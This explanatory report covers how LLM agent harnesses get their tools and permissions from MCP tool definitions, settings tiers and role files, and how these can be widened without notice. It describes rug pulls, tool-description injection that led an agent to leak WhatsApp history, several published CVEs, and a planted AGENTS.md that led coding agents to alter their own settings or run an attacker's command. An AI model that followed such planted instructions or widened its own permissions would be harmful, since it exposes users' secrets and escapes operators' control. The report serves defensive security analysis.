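# Tool-definition and permission files in LLM agents: how tools are added and permissions widened without notice

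## How files give an agent its tools and permissions

An LLM agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, called the *harness*. The model only produces text, so it acts by calling tools, which are operations the harness can carry out at its request, such as reading a file, running a shell command or sending an email. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness as the program that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results and repeats this until the work is done.

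Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The smallest gives the model one tool, a shell, and limits only cost and the number of steps. Claude Code has 43 tools. Codex CLI combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and operating system restrictions. The paper also compares releases across one quarter of 2026 and finds that rules about behaviour moved from the prompt into configuration.

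The *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits, typically approves a set of tools and rules once and then leaves the agent to work. If somebody later edits a file that defines those tools or rules, or a tool server sends a different list of tools, the agent can end up with a tool or permission that the operator never approved.

### A reporting agent

Suppose a small company's data team runs an agent that writes a sales report every Friday. The agent reads figures from a project folder, drafts the report and emails it with a tool named `send_report`, which comes from an outside supplier's mail server. The team approved the tool because it can send only to the team's own address.

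One permission rule lets the agent call `send_report` without asking, so nobody has to wait on Friday evening to approve it. Another denies the agent access to a secrets file, which is in the same folder and contains the team's database passwords. Before sending anything, the agent gives the draft to a *sub-agent* for review. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts and gives a task to. This one can read and search files but cannot change them or send email. A third rule forbids the reporting agent to start any other sub-agent.

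### The path of one tool call

On Friday the harness starts and reads its files. One of them contains an entry for the mail server, with its name and the address or command for reaching it. The harness connects and requests the server's list of tools. Most harnesses do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for servers to offer tools to agents. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support it.

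The server replies with *tool definitions*. In the current standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema*, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts and their allowed values. A server can add a display title, icons, a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behavior.

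The model receives these definitions as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a system prompt, the instructions at the start of the model's input, from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's own system prompt, if there is one. In the template printed in a 2025 edition of Anthropic's documentation, the definitions come before the operator's instructions. A stranger's description of a mail tool therefore appears alongside the operator's instructions. The description also affects which tool the model picks. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request fits the capability in the tool's description and the answer is not already available to it.

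Once the draft is finished, the model produces a call consisting of the name `send_report`, the team's address and the text of the report. No email has gone out yet. Joshi classes the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". The decision belongs to the harness, and for Claude Code Anthropic documents six steps:

1. Hooks run first. These are scripts that the operator has attached to tool calls. A hook can block the call, but a hook that approves it does not skip the next two steps.
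2. A matching deny rule blocks the call.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to a person, or to approval code that the operator has written.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for how often the agent must stop and ask, may settle the matter. The most permissive mode approves nearly every call that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call.
6. Whatever remains goes to a person or to the operator's approval code.

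No hook, deny rule or ask rule covers `send_report`, and the mode is ordinary, so the call passes at the fifth step. The second step would block an attempt to open the secrets file with a file-reading tool.

Vendors check these rules in different orders. In Claude Code, a matching ask rule prompts the user even if a narrower allow rule covers the same call. Docker's agent software checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so the allow rule would take precedence and the user would see no prompt. A team that moved its rules from one product to the other without rereading them could lose a confirmation it was counting on. Both products check deny rules first, which is also a principle in Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions, though a harness Joshi built failed the matching item on Joshi's checklist. A documented order of checks is good evidence of what the vendor intends but weaker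 evidence of what the code does in every case.

The tool runs only at this point, when the harness passes the call to the mail server. The server's code sends the email, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the harness show the user the arguments before sending them. The harness and its operator decide whether to follow these recommendations. The team in the example waived the confirmation by writing its allow rule.

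### Four kinds of definition and where they live

Four kinds of definition settled how that call went and what else the agent could have done. Tool definitions come first, along with the entries that register tool servers. *Permission rules* are lines of policy that allow a class of tool calls, deny it, or require the harness to ask a person. *Role definitions* are files that give an agent or sub-agent its instructions, tools and permission mode. *Delegation rules* govern which sub-agents an agent may start and with what authority. Claude Code arranges them like this:

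| Definition | Who normally writes it | Where it sits | When the harness reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The developer of the tool or server | With the tool's provider; the harness fetches a copy | On connecting, and again when the server announces a change |
| Server registration | A user, a team, an administrator or the maker of a plugin | Organisation-managed, user, project or session tier, or a plugin | At the start of a session, or when a user enables a plugin |
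| Permission rule | Administrators, teams and users; also the harness, after a standing approval | Any tier | At the start, and again when the settings file changes |
| Role definition | A team or user, sometimes the agent at a user's request | Any tier, or a plugin | At the start, and usually within seconds of an edit |
| Delegation rule | Whoever writes the permission rules or the main agent's role | Inside a settings file or a role definition | Together with the file that contains it |

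A *settings tier* is the level at which the harness stores and applies a setting. Administrators deploy the organisation-managed tier to every machine. The user tier is stored in a person's home folder and covers all of that person's projects. The project tier is stored in the project folder and is often copied along with the code. The session tier consists of options that a user gives at launch, which last until the session ends. Anthropic splits the project tier into one file for the whole team and another for a single person's exceptions.

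For a setting that can have only one value, such as the default model, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets one: organisation-managed, then session, then project, then user. So a project's file overrides a user's general preferences. For permission rules, Claude Code instead merges the lists from all the files. A deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. An allow rule at any level takes effect if no deny or ask rule covers the same call and administrators have not restricted permission rules to their own. Anyone who can write to just one of these files can therefore give the agent a permission that appears in none of the others.

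The project tier deserves the most suspicion because its author may be a colleague, a contractor or a stranger. Joshi lists project files among six kinds of input that a harness should treat only as data until its permission layer decides otherwise. Claude Code partly follows this idea. According to Anthropic's documentation, allow rules in a project's shared file take effect only after the user marks the folder as trusted, while deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict what the agent does.

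When a harness reads a file matters as much as where the file is. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve harnesses in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* and found that some sources of text load only at launch and others load while the agent is working. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, to the current session. This lets a user correct a rule without restarting, but it also means that the rules in force can change during a session.

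An entry that registers a tool server can add tools that the file does not list. The team's entry for the mail server gives only a name and an address, so a reader of the file cannot tell which tools the server will offer next week. Claude Code asks the user to approve a server that a project file registers, and Anthropic lets administrators fix the set of servers for a whole organisation or switch MCP off. But judging each server separately can miss risks that come from combining their tools. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and a post about tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) attributes the risk to the session as a whole. For example, an agent that can both read files and send email can mail out a password, even though each tool looks harmless alone.

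The deny rule on the secrets file covers less than its author may think. In Claude Code, such a rule applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that the harness recognises as reading files, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the file tools and the shell as separate paths to the same data, where a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The fix is a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the commands the agent runs and every process they start. Course slides from UT Austin sort these controls by what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The team wrote its deny rule to limit what the agent can touch, and a sandbox enforces that limit more firmly.

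Role definitions are ordinary text files with a short header followed by the sub-agent's instructions. Anthropic suggests having Claude write the file and then checking it. When someone edits the file, the next delegation normally uses the new version without a restart. The reviewer in the example is read-only because its header lists only reading and searching tools.

An operator writes a delegation rule as a deny rule that names a sub-agent or as a list in the main agent's role definition, rather than in a separate file. The rule would be easy to leave out, and the omission would be hard to notice because Claude Code, in its default mode, does not ask before it starts a sub-agent. In the example, only the delegation rule keeps the reporting agent from handing its work to another role in the folder.

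### Description, schema and code

A tool definition describes code that lives somewhere else, and people who approve tools easily run together the description, the schema and the code.

The description of `send_report` might be "sends the weekly report to the team". It influences when the model picks the tool, and it is probably what the team read before approving the tool, but it doesn't restrict what the tool does. The input schema is stricter because it lists only one permitted value for the recipient. However, only the program on the supplier's server, which connects to a mail service, determines who gets the email.

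The supplier could change the program to send a copy elsewhere without changing the description or the schema. Or the supplier could change the schema to accept any address and keep the reassuring description. Schemas can also permit more than they appear to. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a schema that asks only for "an object" accepts any arguments, so the standard recommends that a tool without parameters explicitly refuse any arguments.

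The standard requires the server to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls. If the supplier's server does not validate its inputs, the limit to the team's address is only an instruction that the model may not follow.

Claude Code's permission rules mostly cannot catch the difference. A deny or ask rule can match an argument of a built-in tool. For a tool from an MCP server, Anthropic supports this only through a deny rule that the user passes at launch, and the harness skips any such rule in a settings file. No allow rule can match an argument in this way. The team's allow rule therefore covers every call to `send_report`, with any recipients the schema permits and the server accepts at the time, although the team thought it was approving only emails to its own members.

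Names and annotations offer little further help. A tool's name is unique only within its server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The standard recommends that harnesses tell them apart, for example by adding a server prefix. Annotations also come from the server, and a harness must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts that server.

### Three ways in which authority goes astray

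Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that steers the model as an instruction would. The model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of a spreadsheet cell in the same form, and training it to prioritize the operator's instructions helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In all twelve harnesses that Li and colleagues tested, untrusted content could move into places that the agent trusts more or keeps for longer.

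A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a mail server holds the password to a mail account, while the author of a poisoned spreadsheet does not. If that author can steer the agent, and the server doesn't check on whose behalf the agent is calling, the server will still send the email. Model Context Protocol guidance addresses the same problem for identifiers that a server hands out, such as a shopping cart number. It describes each identifier as "a name, not a capability", so a server with authenticated callers should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

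The gap between time of check and time of use is the period after a program approves something and before it acts on it, during which that thing can change. If a person approves a tool definition in March and the agent uses it in June, the gap is three months. For a file, the gap may last milliseconds, and Claude Code narrows it by confirming, when a tool opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the location it checked.

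## What a user's approval covers

When someone on the data team approved `send_report`, the harness stored a record of the approval so it wouldn't have to ask every Friday. At each later start, it compares that record with what it finds and, if they match, goes ahead without asking again. An approval therefore covers whatever still matches the record, which may be more or less than the person intended.

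The record of an approval can be a folder, in which case everything in the folder counts as approved, including files added later. It can be a name, such as that of the mail server's entry in the project file. It can be the exact content of a definition, usually stored as a fingerprint, a short value computed from the text that changes if any character does. Storing a fingerprint and prompting the user again when it no longer matches is called *pinning*. Or the record can describe the authority the person granted, here permission to send the report to the team's own address, so that the harness prompts the user again only when a change would allow more.

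The table shows whether the team's old approval would still cover four later changes under each reading.

| Later change | Folder | Name | Exact tool definition | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The supplier lets the tool send to any address | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A colleague points the entry at another company's server, which sends an identical definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
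| The supplier's program starts copying reports elsewhere, with the definition unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The team probably thought it was approving authority, which is also the hardest reading to enforce. To notice that the tool can now send anywhere, a person or a program has to compare what the old and new schemas permit. Nothing in the definition reveals the secret copying, so only a control on the server or the network could stop it. Exact content is much easier to check, but users would have to approve every corrected typo. The check also depends on what goes into the fingerprint. If the harness included the server's address along with the tool definition, it would detect the switch to another company.

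### What MCP asks of servers and clients

The Model Context Protocol lets a server change its tools at any time. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog. When a client requests the tool list, the server must return the tools available to that client at that moment. The list may depend on the caller's credentials, so a client with limited access sees fewer tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list can no longer vary from one connection to another. This helps an administrator who checks a list on behalf of colleagues, as long as the server follows the rule.

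A server can declare that it announces changes to its tool list. The standard recommends, but does not require, that such a server send a notice whenever the list changes, and only subscribed clients receive it. The notice contains only the fact that the list has changed. The client has to request the list again, and the reply does not mark which definitions are new or different.

Clients, too, have mostly recommendations to follow, and the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools do not mention asking the user again when a definition changes. Rashidi (2026) notes in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that the change notice serves to refresh a stored list and does not address renewing the user's consent. The March 2025 edition of the standard, copied in r3-yamauchi's *Kintone MCP Server* (2025), did require explicit consent before a client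 invoked any tool. But that consent covers the call, not the tool's definition, so a user who confirms every call to `send_report` may still never learn that its description or schema has changed.

Most changes are presumably innocent. In *MCP*, a 2026 thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add the user's own tools after login, or that add tools for a particular programming framework once they recognise the project. Users in the thread complained that Cursor and Claude Code ignored the notices during a session, so the new tools did not appear until a restart. Ignoring the notices offers little protection against an unwanted change, because a client that fetches the list again at the next start picks up the change then.

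### The rug pull

Security researchers call it a *rug pull* when a server gets approval for a harmless tool definition and later changes it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) describes a malicious server that changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. The company compared this to package indexes such as PyPI, the public collection of Python software, where people have uploaded packages and later added harmful code to them. A few days later, Elena Cross called the problem "silent redefinition" in *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, which imagines a tool that looks safe on the first day and is sending the user's access keys to an attacker by the seventh.

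A changed tool description can cause harm because the model may follow instructions in it, including instructions about other tools. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs with two servers, one giving access to a WhatsApp account and the other offering a trivial fact of the day. The fact-of-the-day tool later changed its definition, and the new text led the agent to send the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp server. The user had good reason to trust the WhatsApp server, whose definitions had not changed, but the client had failed to compare the other server's description with the one the user had approved. Willison proposes that clients show users the original description and alert them if it changes.

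The data team's approval of `send_report` is therefore only as reliable as its approval of every other server in the session. If the team had added a server for exchange rates, a new description from that server could affect what the agent writes in its reports, even if the mail supplier had changed nothing.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, list the rug pull as one of 38 threats to MCP systems. They included a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in production. They attribute the rug pull to the lack of any mandatory check on content, since a client trusts a server based on its web address or local path. This is another form of approval by name, because the address stays the same when the tools behind it change.

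There is much stronger evidence that the attack works than that criminals use it. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, classes the WhatsApp demonstration as research rather than a compromise of a real user, and by April 2026 it had found no publicly named victim of a tool definition changed after approval. Security vendors have a strong incentive to publicise victims, so this is some evidence that criminals rarely use the attack. It is weaker evidence than it would be for a more visible attack, because victims may not notice a change that their software does not report.

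### Same name, different command

A rug pull requires a dishonest or compromised server, but in a shared project, anyone who can edit the file that registers the servers can achieve something similar. If a server runs on the user's own machine, the harness runs the command in that server's entry with the user's privileges.

Until July 2025, Cursor tied approval of such an entry to its name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that once a user had approved an entry, Cursor ran whatever command later appeared under that name each time the user opened the project, without comparing it to the approved command. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported this to Cursor on 16 July, and version 1.3 came out on 29 July. In their tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new approval prompt.

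MITRE's vulnerability record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or high. The attacker needed write access to a branch the victim was using or a way to write files on the victim's machine, and the victim had to have approved a server already. An assessment added to the record in early August 2025 notes no known exploitation. Cursor's fix tied approval to the exact content of a server's entry instead of its name. A remote server can change its tool list without changing its entry, so this fix alone would not stop a rug pull.

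Claude Code had a similar design. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* examined two versions in early 2026 and found that after a user approved a project's server, Claude Code stored only the server's name. The approval prompt displayed the command and its arguments, but Claude Code checked neither on later launches. Belt proposed storing a fingerprint of the whole entry and showing the user what had changed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a category for reports it does not treat as vulnerabilities, reasoning that anyone who can edit the file already has significant trust within the project.

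Kev Breen found a broader version of the problem and described it in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (6 August 2026). In Breen's scenario, the maintainer of an open source project trusts the project's folder once. Months later, the maintainer switches to a stranger's branch to review it and opens Claude Code to help. Before the maintainer types anything, and even if nobody has signed in, Claude Code starts a program that the branch's configuration specifies. The approval applied to the folder, and the harness did not check whether the configuration had changed since the maintainer granted trust.

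The two reports do not fully agree on whether adding a server triggers a prompt. In the code that Belt examined, a server with an unfamiliar name still triggered one, as Anthropic's documentation describes. Breen's branch added a server, and Breen reports no prompt. Different versions or settings may explain the discrepancy. Anthropic did not dispute the behaviour in its reply to Breen and called it "working as designed".

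Breen proposes that when the user grants trust, the harness should fingerprint every file the agent treats as executable configuration, then compare the fingerprints at each launch. If a file has changed, the harness would withdraw trust, name the file and ask the user again. Breen admits that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored fingerprints, and that some users would click through the new prompt without reading it.

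### The workspace-trust argument

Anthropic was not alone in rejecting such reports. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how the security company reported the same pattern in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in February 2026. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability, and their reasons were similar enough to state as one argument:

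1. The user trusted the folder, and that trust covers what the folder contains later, including other branches.
2. Configuration is code. Someone who can change a project's configuration can usually change its program as well, so the ability to change configuration adds little.
3. Reviewing code is the user's job, and developers already have pull requests and code review for it.

If all of this is right, a harness that runs changed configuration does not cross a security boundary. Anthropic told Breen that a malicious change to an already trusted repository is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

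To support its claim about folders, Anthropic cites Microsoft's editor VS Code, which also does not repeat its trust prompt when new files are pulled into a trusted workspace. The comparison holds for new files in general, but not for the kind in dispute. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Mindgard quotes, users must confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it to a workspace or change its configuration.

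Users probably also don't know how much they are agreeing to. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's trust dialog used to warn about MCP servers that came with a project and let the user continue with MCP switched off, but version 2.1 replaced it with a general safety check that does not mention MCP. Mindgard adds that an approval extends to people who join later, so one given in January also covers a contractor who joins in July. Breen concedes that Anthropic is right under its own threat model but objects to that model, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone opens against it. The vendors seem to describe accurately what their software does with an approval, but they do not seem to have shown that users meant to approve so much.

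The claim that configuration is code is stronger. A developer who pulls a malicious commit and then runs the project's tests will run the attacker's code whether or not an agent is involved. Mindgard accepts that configuration is executable but draws the opposite conclusion. GitHub's automation service also runs instructions stored in a repository, but a maintainer may have to approve a run triggered by an outsider's pull request, and GitHub advises looking especially carefully at changes to the files that define those runs. The comparison with running tests also fails for someone who is only reading the files. Opening a stranger's file in an ordinary text editor doesn't execute it, and the maintainer in Breen's scenario had not yet decided to run anything.

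That scenario also weakens the claim about review, because the maintainer was doing the job that the argument assigns to users, and the harm came from opening the tool meant to help with it. Breen advises reading the configuration files before switching branches, which works for people who know they have to. Mindgard objects that other people can easily miss a one-word change in a forty-file pull request, particularly if they do not know that the word determines which program starts. Often a colleague reviews the change, and the user just receives the result.

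Anthropic made a related reply to OX Security, another security company. OX researchers had found that software built on Anthropic's MCP code would run any operating system command given as the way to start a local server, even when no server started. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with this kind of server, and held the developers who use the code responsible for securing it. "Developers are not security engineers," the OX researchers answered. They argued that tens of thousands of developers cannot each find and fix a flaw in shared code, so it should be fixed in the protocol and its official software.

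Anthropic's replies to OX and to Breen are hard to reconcile. Its answer to OX depends on a user having approved the change to the file, but it told Breen that once a user has trusted the folder, later changes need no further approval. The replies would be consistent if switching to the branch counted as the maintainer's approval of the new file. But the maintainer would then have approved the file before reading it, which is a much weaker kind of permission than the answer to OX suggests.

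Even if the workspace-trust argument is sound, it applies only to files in the folder. The data team's mail supplier can change the definition of `send_report` on its own server, without a commit or pull request. The team has nothing to review unless its harness keeps the old definition and shows what changed.

### How often definitions change

OpenAI's reviewer also objected that if a harness prompts users again after every change, they will get tired of the prompts and approve them unread, and that several developer tools might each prompt them about the same change. Mindgard replies that a project's configuration usually stays the same for months, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week. It gives no counts to support this.

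*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) provides figures on a related question, how many servers' registry records and descriptions change over time. The study reconstructs 120 observations of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, over the 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026. It covers 19,099 servers, and the registry grew from 3,510 entries to 18,966 during that period. At each observation, Bharti fingerprinted each server's whole record and, separately, its description, and counted a server as changed if its fingerprint differed at any point in the period.

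Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed, and 3.3% of the descriptions did. Over the full 89 days the figures were about 19% and 7%, though those figures are based on far less independent data. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A simple projection from the daily rate assumes that every change falls on a different server, so it predicts that 36% of records will change within a month, three times the true share.

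The daily rates give a rough idea of how many questions a user would face. On a typical day, about 1.5% of records changed. If the harness asked about every changed record, a user with ten average servers would answer about four questions a month, most of them caused by one or two busy servers. If it asked only about changed descriptions, there would be fewer than one a month. Either number looks bearable for one person, but a company with hundreds of servers would need someone to do this as part of their job.

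These rates measure changes to registry records, not to the text that models read. The registry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters. The tool descriptions and schemas come from the servers, and Bharti did not observe them. A server can rewrite every tool without changing its registry entry, and a new version number changes the record even if no tool has changed. The study also does not try to separate malicious changes from ordinary ones.

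An old audit is hard to keep current by watching only the servers that have changed before. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. About half of all description changes came from new servers, which had no history to rank. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its fingerprint changes and periodically rechecking the whole catalogue.

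### What the approval screen leaves out

Asking users again helps only if they can see what they are approving. In 2025 Invariant Labs found that clients typically showed users a simplified version of a tool's description while the model received all of it. Cursor's dialog for confirming a tool call also hid part of the arguments, even in its extended view. In the Claude Code versions that Belt tested, the approval prompt omitted a server's web address and the environment settings passed to its program.

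Rashidi found more generally that an approval screen can omit text that still reaches the model, because MCP does not require the displayed text to match the model's input, and no check compares them. Rashidi's fix is to show the exact tool definition on the approval screen.

Pinning is limited because a fingerprint protects the definition as the server sent it, including any part that the screen left out. If the data team approved a description with a hidden sentence in it, the fingerprint would match every Friday and the harness would not ask for approval again. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, fingerprints were still only a proposal for the MCP standard on 1 May 2026, so harness developers who wanted them had to build their own.

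## Tools added without notice

A fingerprint protects only the tool definitions that the data team has approved, not tools the team has never seen. A *silent addition* occurs when the agent gains a new tool and nobody tells or asks the operator. Suppose the mail supplier's server offers only `send_report` in March but also offers `search_mailbox` by June. The new tool is a silent addition if the harness passes both definitions to the model without notifying the team.

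A harness can distinguish added tools from changed ones by comparing the old tool list with the new one. A tool counts as added if its name was not on the old list, and as changed if its name was there but its description or schema is different. This classification depends partly on how suppliers name their tools. If a supplier replaces `send_report` with `send_report_2`, the supplier probably considers this an update, but the comparison shows one tool removed and another added.

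A harness that pins tools by storing one fingerprint per approved tool can miss an added tool. It has no fingerprint to compare the new tool with, so it could confirm every old definition and still let the new tool through. The harness can close this gap by treating any tool without a stored approval as unapproved, or by fingerprinting the whole list.

An agent can have a tool available without having permission to call it. The team's allow rule names only `send_report`, so in Claude Code's ordinary mode a call to `search_mailbox` would wait for a person to approve it. If the team had allowed every tool from the mail server, the call would go through on Friday evening with nobody watching.

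An agent can gain new tools in three ways. A connected server can add a tool to its list, a project folder can contain a file that registers a server, or the agent or another program can write a registration into the user's settings.

### Effects of a tool that nobody has called

A new tool can affect the agent's work before the agent ever calls it, because the model reads its description along with all the others. The WhatsApp demonstration relied on this, but it can also happen without malice. Since the model chooses tools by their descriptions, it might call a new tool that "emails the weekly sales report to everyone who needs it" when it used to call `send_report`.

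How much weight a model gives a description depends partly on where the harness puts it. AI companies train their models to rank parts of the input by priority, with the developer's instructions near the top and tool results near the bottom. Li and colleagues found that seven of twelve harnesses put the names and descriptions of *skills*, short instruction files for particular kinds of task, in the highest-priority part. The harness loads the name and description before the agent decides to use a skill, and loads the body only afterward. A stranger's one-line description can therefore have the same priority as the vendor's own rules.

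A local server can do harm more directly, because the harness has to start the server's program before it can request the server's tools. *TrustFall* (Utevsky, May 2026), a study for the security company Adversa AI, found that Claude Code starts the program before the model has done anything. The program runs with the user's privileges and outside any sandbox, so it can read the user's keys and other projects and connect to the internet.

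Starting a server is not a tool call, so the rules for tool calls do not apply to it. The data team's deny rule on the secrets file would not stop a local server from opening that file, just as it would not stop a script. Sandboxing the server's process would prevent this, and so would asking the user before the server starts, if the user said no.

### One more tool from a connected server

Code review cannot catch an extra tool listed by a server the team has already approved, just as it cannot catch a changed definition. If the harness compared the server's current tool names with its earlier list, it could withhold any new tool from the model until someone approved it.

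Users often want the opposite, as the complaints in the Cursor forum thread showed. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw already watch their skill folders while the agent is working and load new or edited skills immediately. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can also find and install skills from the internet on their own, which their makers present as a selling point. An operator who lists an agent's abilities may therefore find the list out of date within an hour.

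### A project that brings its own server

A project file can register a server for everyone who opens the folder. This helps teams share tools, but it also lets a stranger propose a program to run on the machine of anyone who opens their project.

The obvious safeguard is to run nothing until the user says they trust the folder, but Claude Code did not do this reliably until autumn 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records that a bug in the trust dialog's implementation let versions before 1.0.111 run code from a project before the user accepted the dialog. The user only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. According to Utevsky, this code included MCP servers that the project itself had approved. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.0.111 made servers wait for the dialog,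 and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything. An assessment attached to MITRE's record on 3 October 2025 lists no known exploitation.

After the fix, a great deal depended on the dialog. Utevsky compared the dialogs of four command-line coding tools, all of which started a project's servers as soon as the user accepted:

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the project's servers? | Preselected answer |
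|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Each dialog preselects trust, so pressing Enter once accepts it. Only Gemini CLI's dialog lets a careful user see which servers are about to start. Claude Code's dialog mentions reading, editing and executing files "here". Most people would probably take that to mean the project folder, but a server's process can reach anything the user can.

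Claude Code is also supposed to ask about each server that a project registers, but Utevsky found that the project's own settings file could give that approval in advance, either for all of its servers or for specific ones by name. This may explain why Belt saw a prompt for an unfamiliar server and Breen did not. Claude Code did not check whether the approval came from the same project that registered the server.

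When a project file requests the most permissive permission mode, Claude Code shows the user a second warning in red, with refusal preselected. Advance approval of servers gets no such warning, though Utevsky argues that it is more dangerous because it starts a program without waiting for the model to choose an action. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning on one does not mean a boundary is missing on the other. It declined the report on the basis of the workspace-trust argument.

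Adversa AI objects that users cannot meaningfully agree to something the dialog leaves out. It does not dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary, and the reply about surfaces does not address this objection.

Claude Code shows no trust dialog when it runs through Anthropic's official component for automated builds, the services many software teams use to run tests and other programs on each proposed change. The component has no terminal in which to show the dialog, so it skips the dialog and enables the project's servers automatically. A stranger who proposes a change containing a server registration can therefore get that server started without anyone's consent on the build machine, which often holds passwords and signing keys. Utevsky demonstrated this on a test project with a planted secret, which reached the researchers' collection address seconds after the build began. Utevsky's proposed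 fix is to run the agent only on changes that a person has already reviewed, on a machine without production secrets.

For people at their own computers, Utevsky proposes that Claude Code ignore advance approvals from any file inside the project and ask about each new server, with refusal as the default. Administrators can already switch off advance approval in the organisation-managed settings, which a project cannot override. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company has rarely seen organisations do this.

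Anthropic fixed three related flaws between October 2025 and March 2026, but Utevsky complains that each fix dealt with one setting and left the general trust in project files unchanged. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, Check Point also found that developers had accidentally included Claude Code's local settings file, which is meant to stay on one person's machine, in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages (under 1%).

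### A registration in the user's own settings

An entry in the user's own settings applies to every project, so it lasts longer than one in a project file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) documents an attempt to add such an entry. The company, which sells monitoring for agents, found a planted AGENTS.md, a file coding agents read for project instructions, in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like routine engineering notes but told the agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and nobody knows how the file got there.

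The researchers then gave the same file to OpenAI's Codex on an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a tool server to its machine-wide settings, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. The command ran in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The command runs when the server starts, so the attack would work even if the server never offered the agent a tool.

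Codex lacked an effective check on who had added the server. Before starting any newly added server, it could show the user the command and ask for confirmation. The finding also shows a weakness in Utevsky's proposal, which would accept advance approvals from the user's settings because a project cannot ship those files, although a project's instructions may still lead the agent to edit them.

Claude Code was harder to attack. The researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to redirect its requests to another server rather than add a tool. Claude Code normally asks a person before making such a change and often refuses, but it made the change about half the time, which exposed the user's login token. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code within the same session. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the change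 went into a project settings file. This seems to conflict with Utevsky, who lists a January 2026 fix that stopped project files from redirecting requests, but the fix may apply only until the user trusts the folder.

All these rates come from Forever Security, and they describe what happens once an agent reads the file, not how often people encounter one. About half of the company's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but if those customers are mostly companies, a whole firm could be counted because of a single employee. The download is also easier to notice than Forever Security suggests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tested a demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first.

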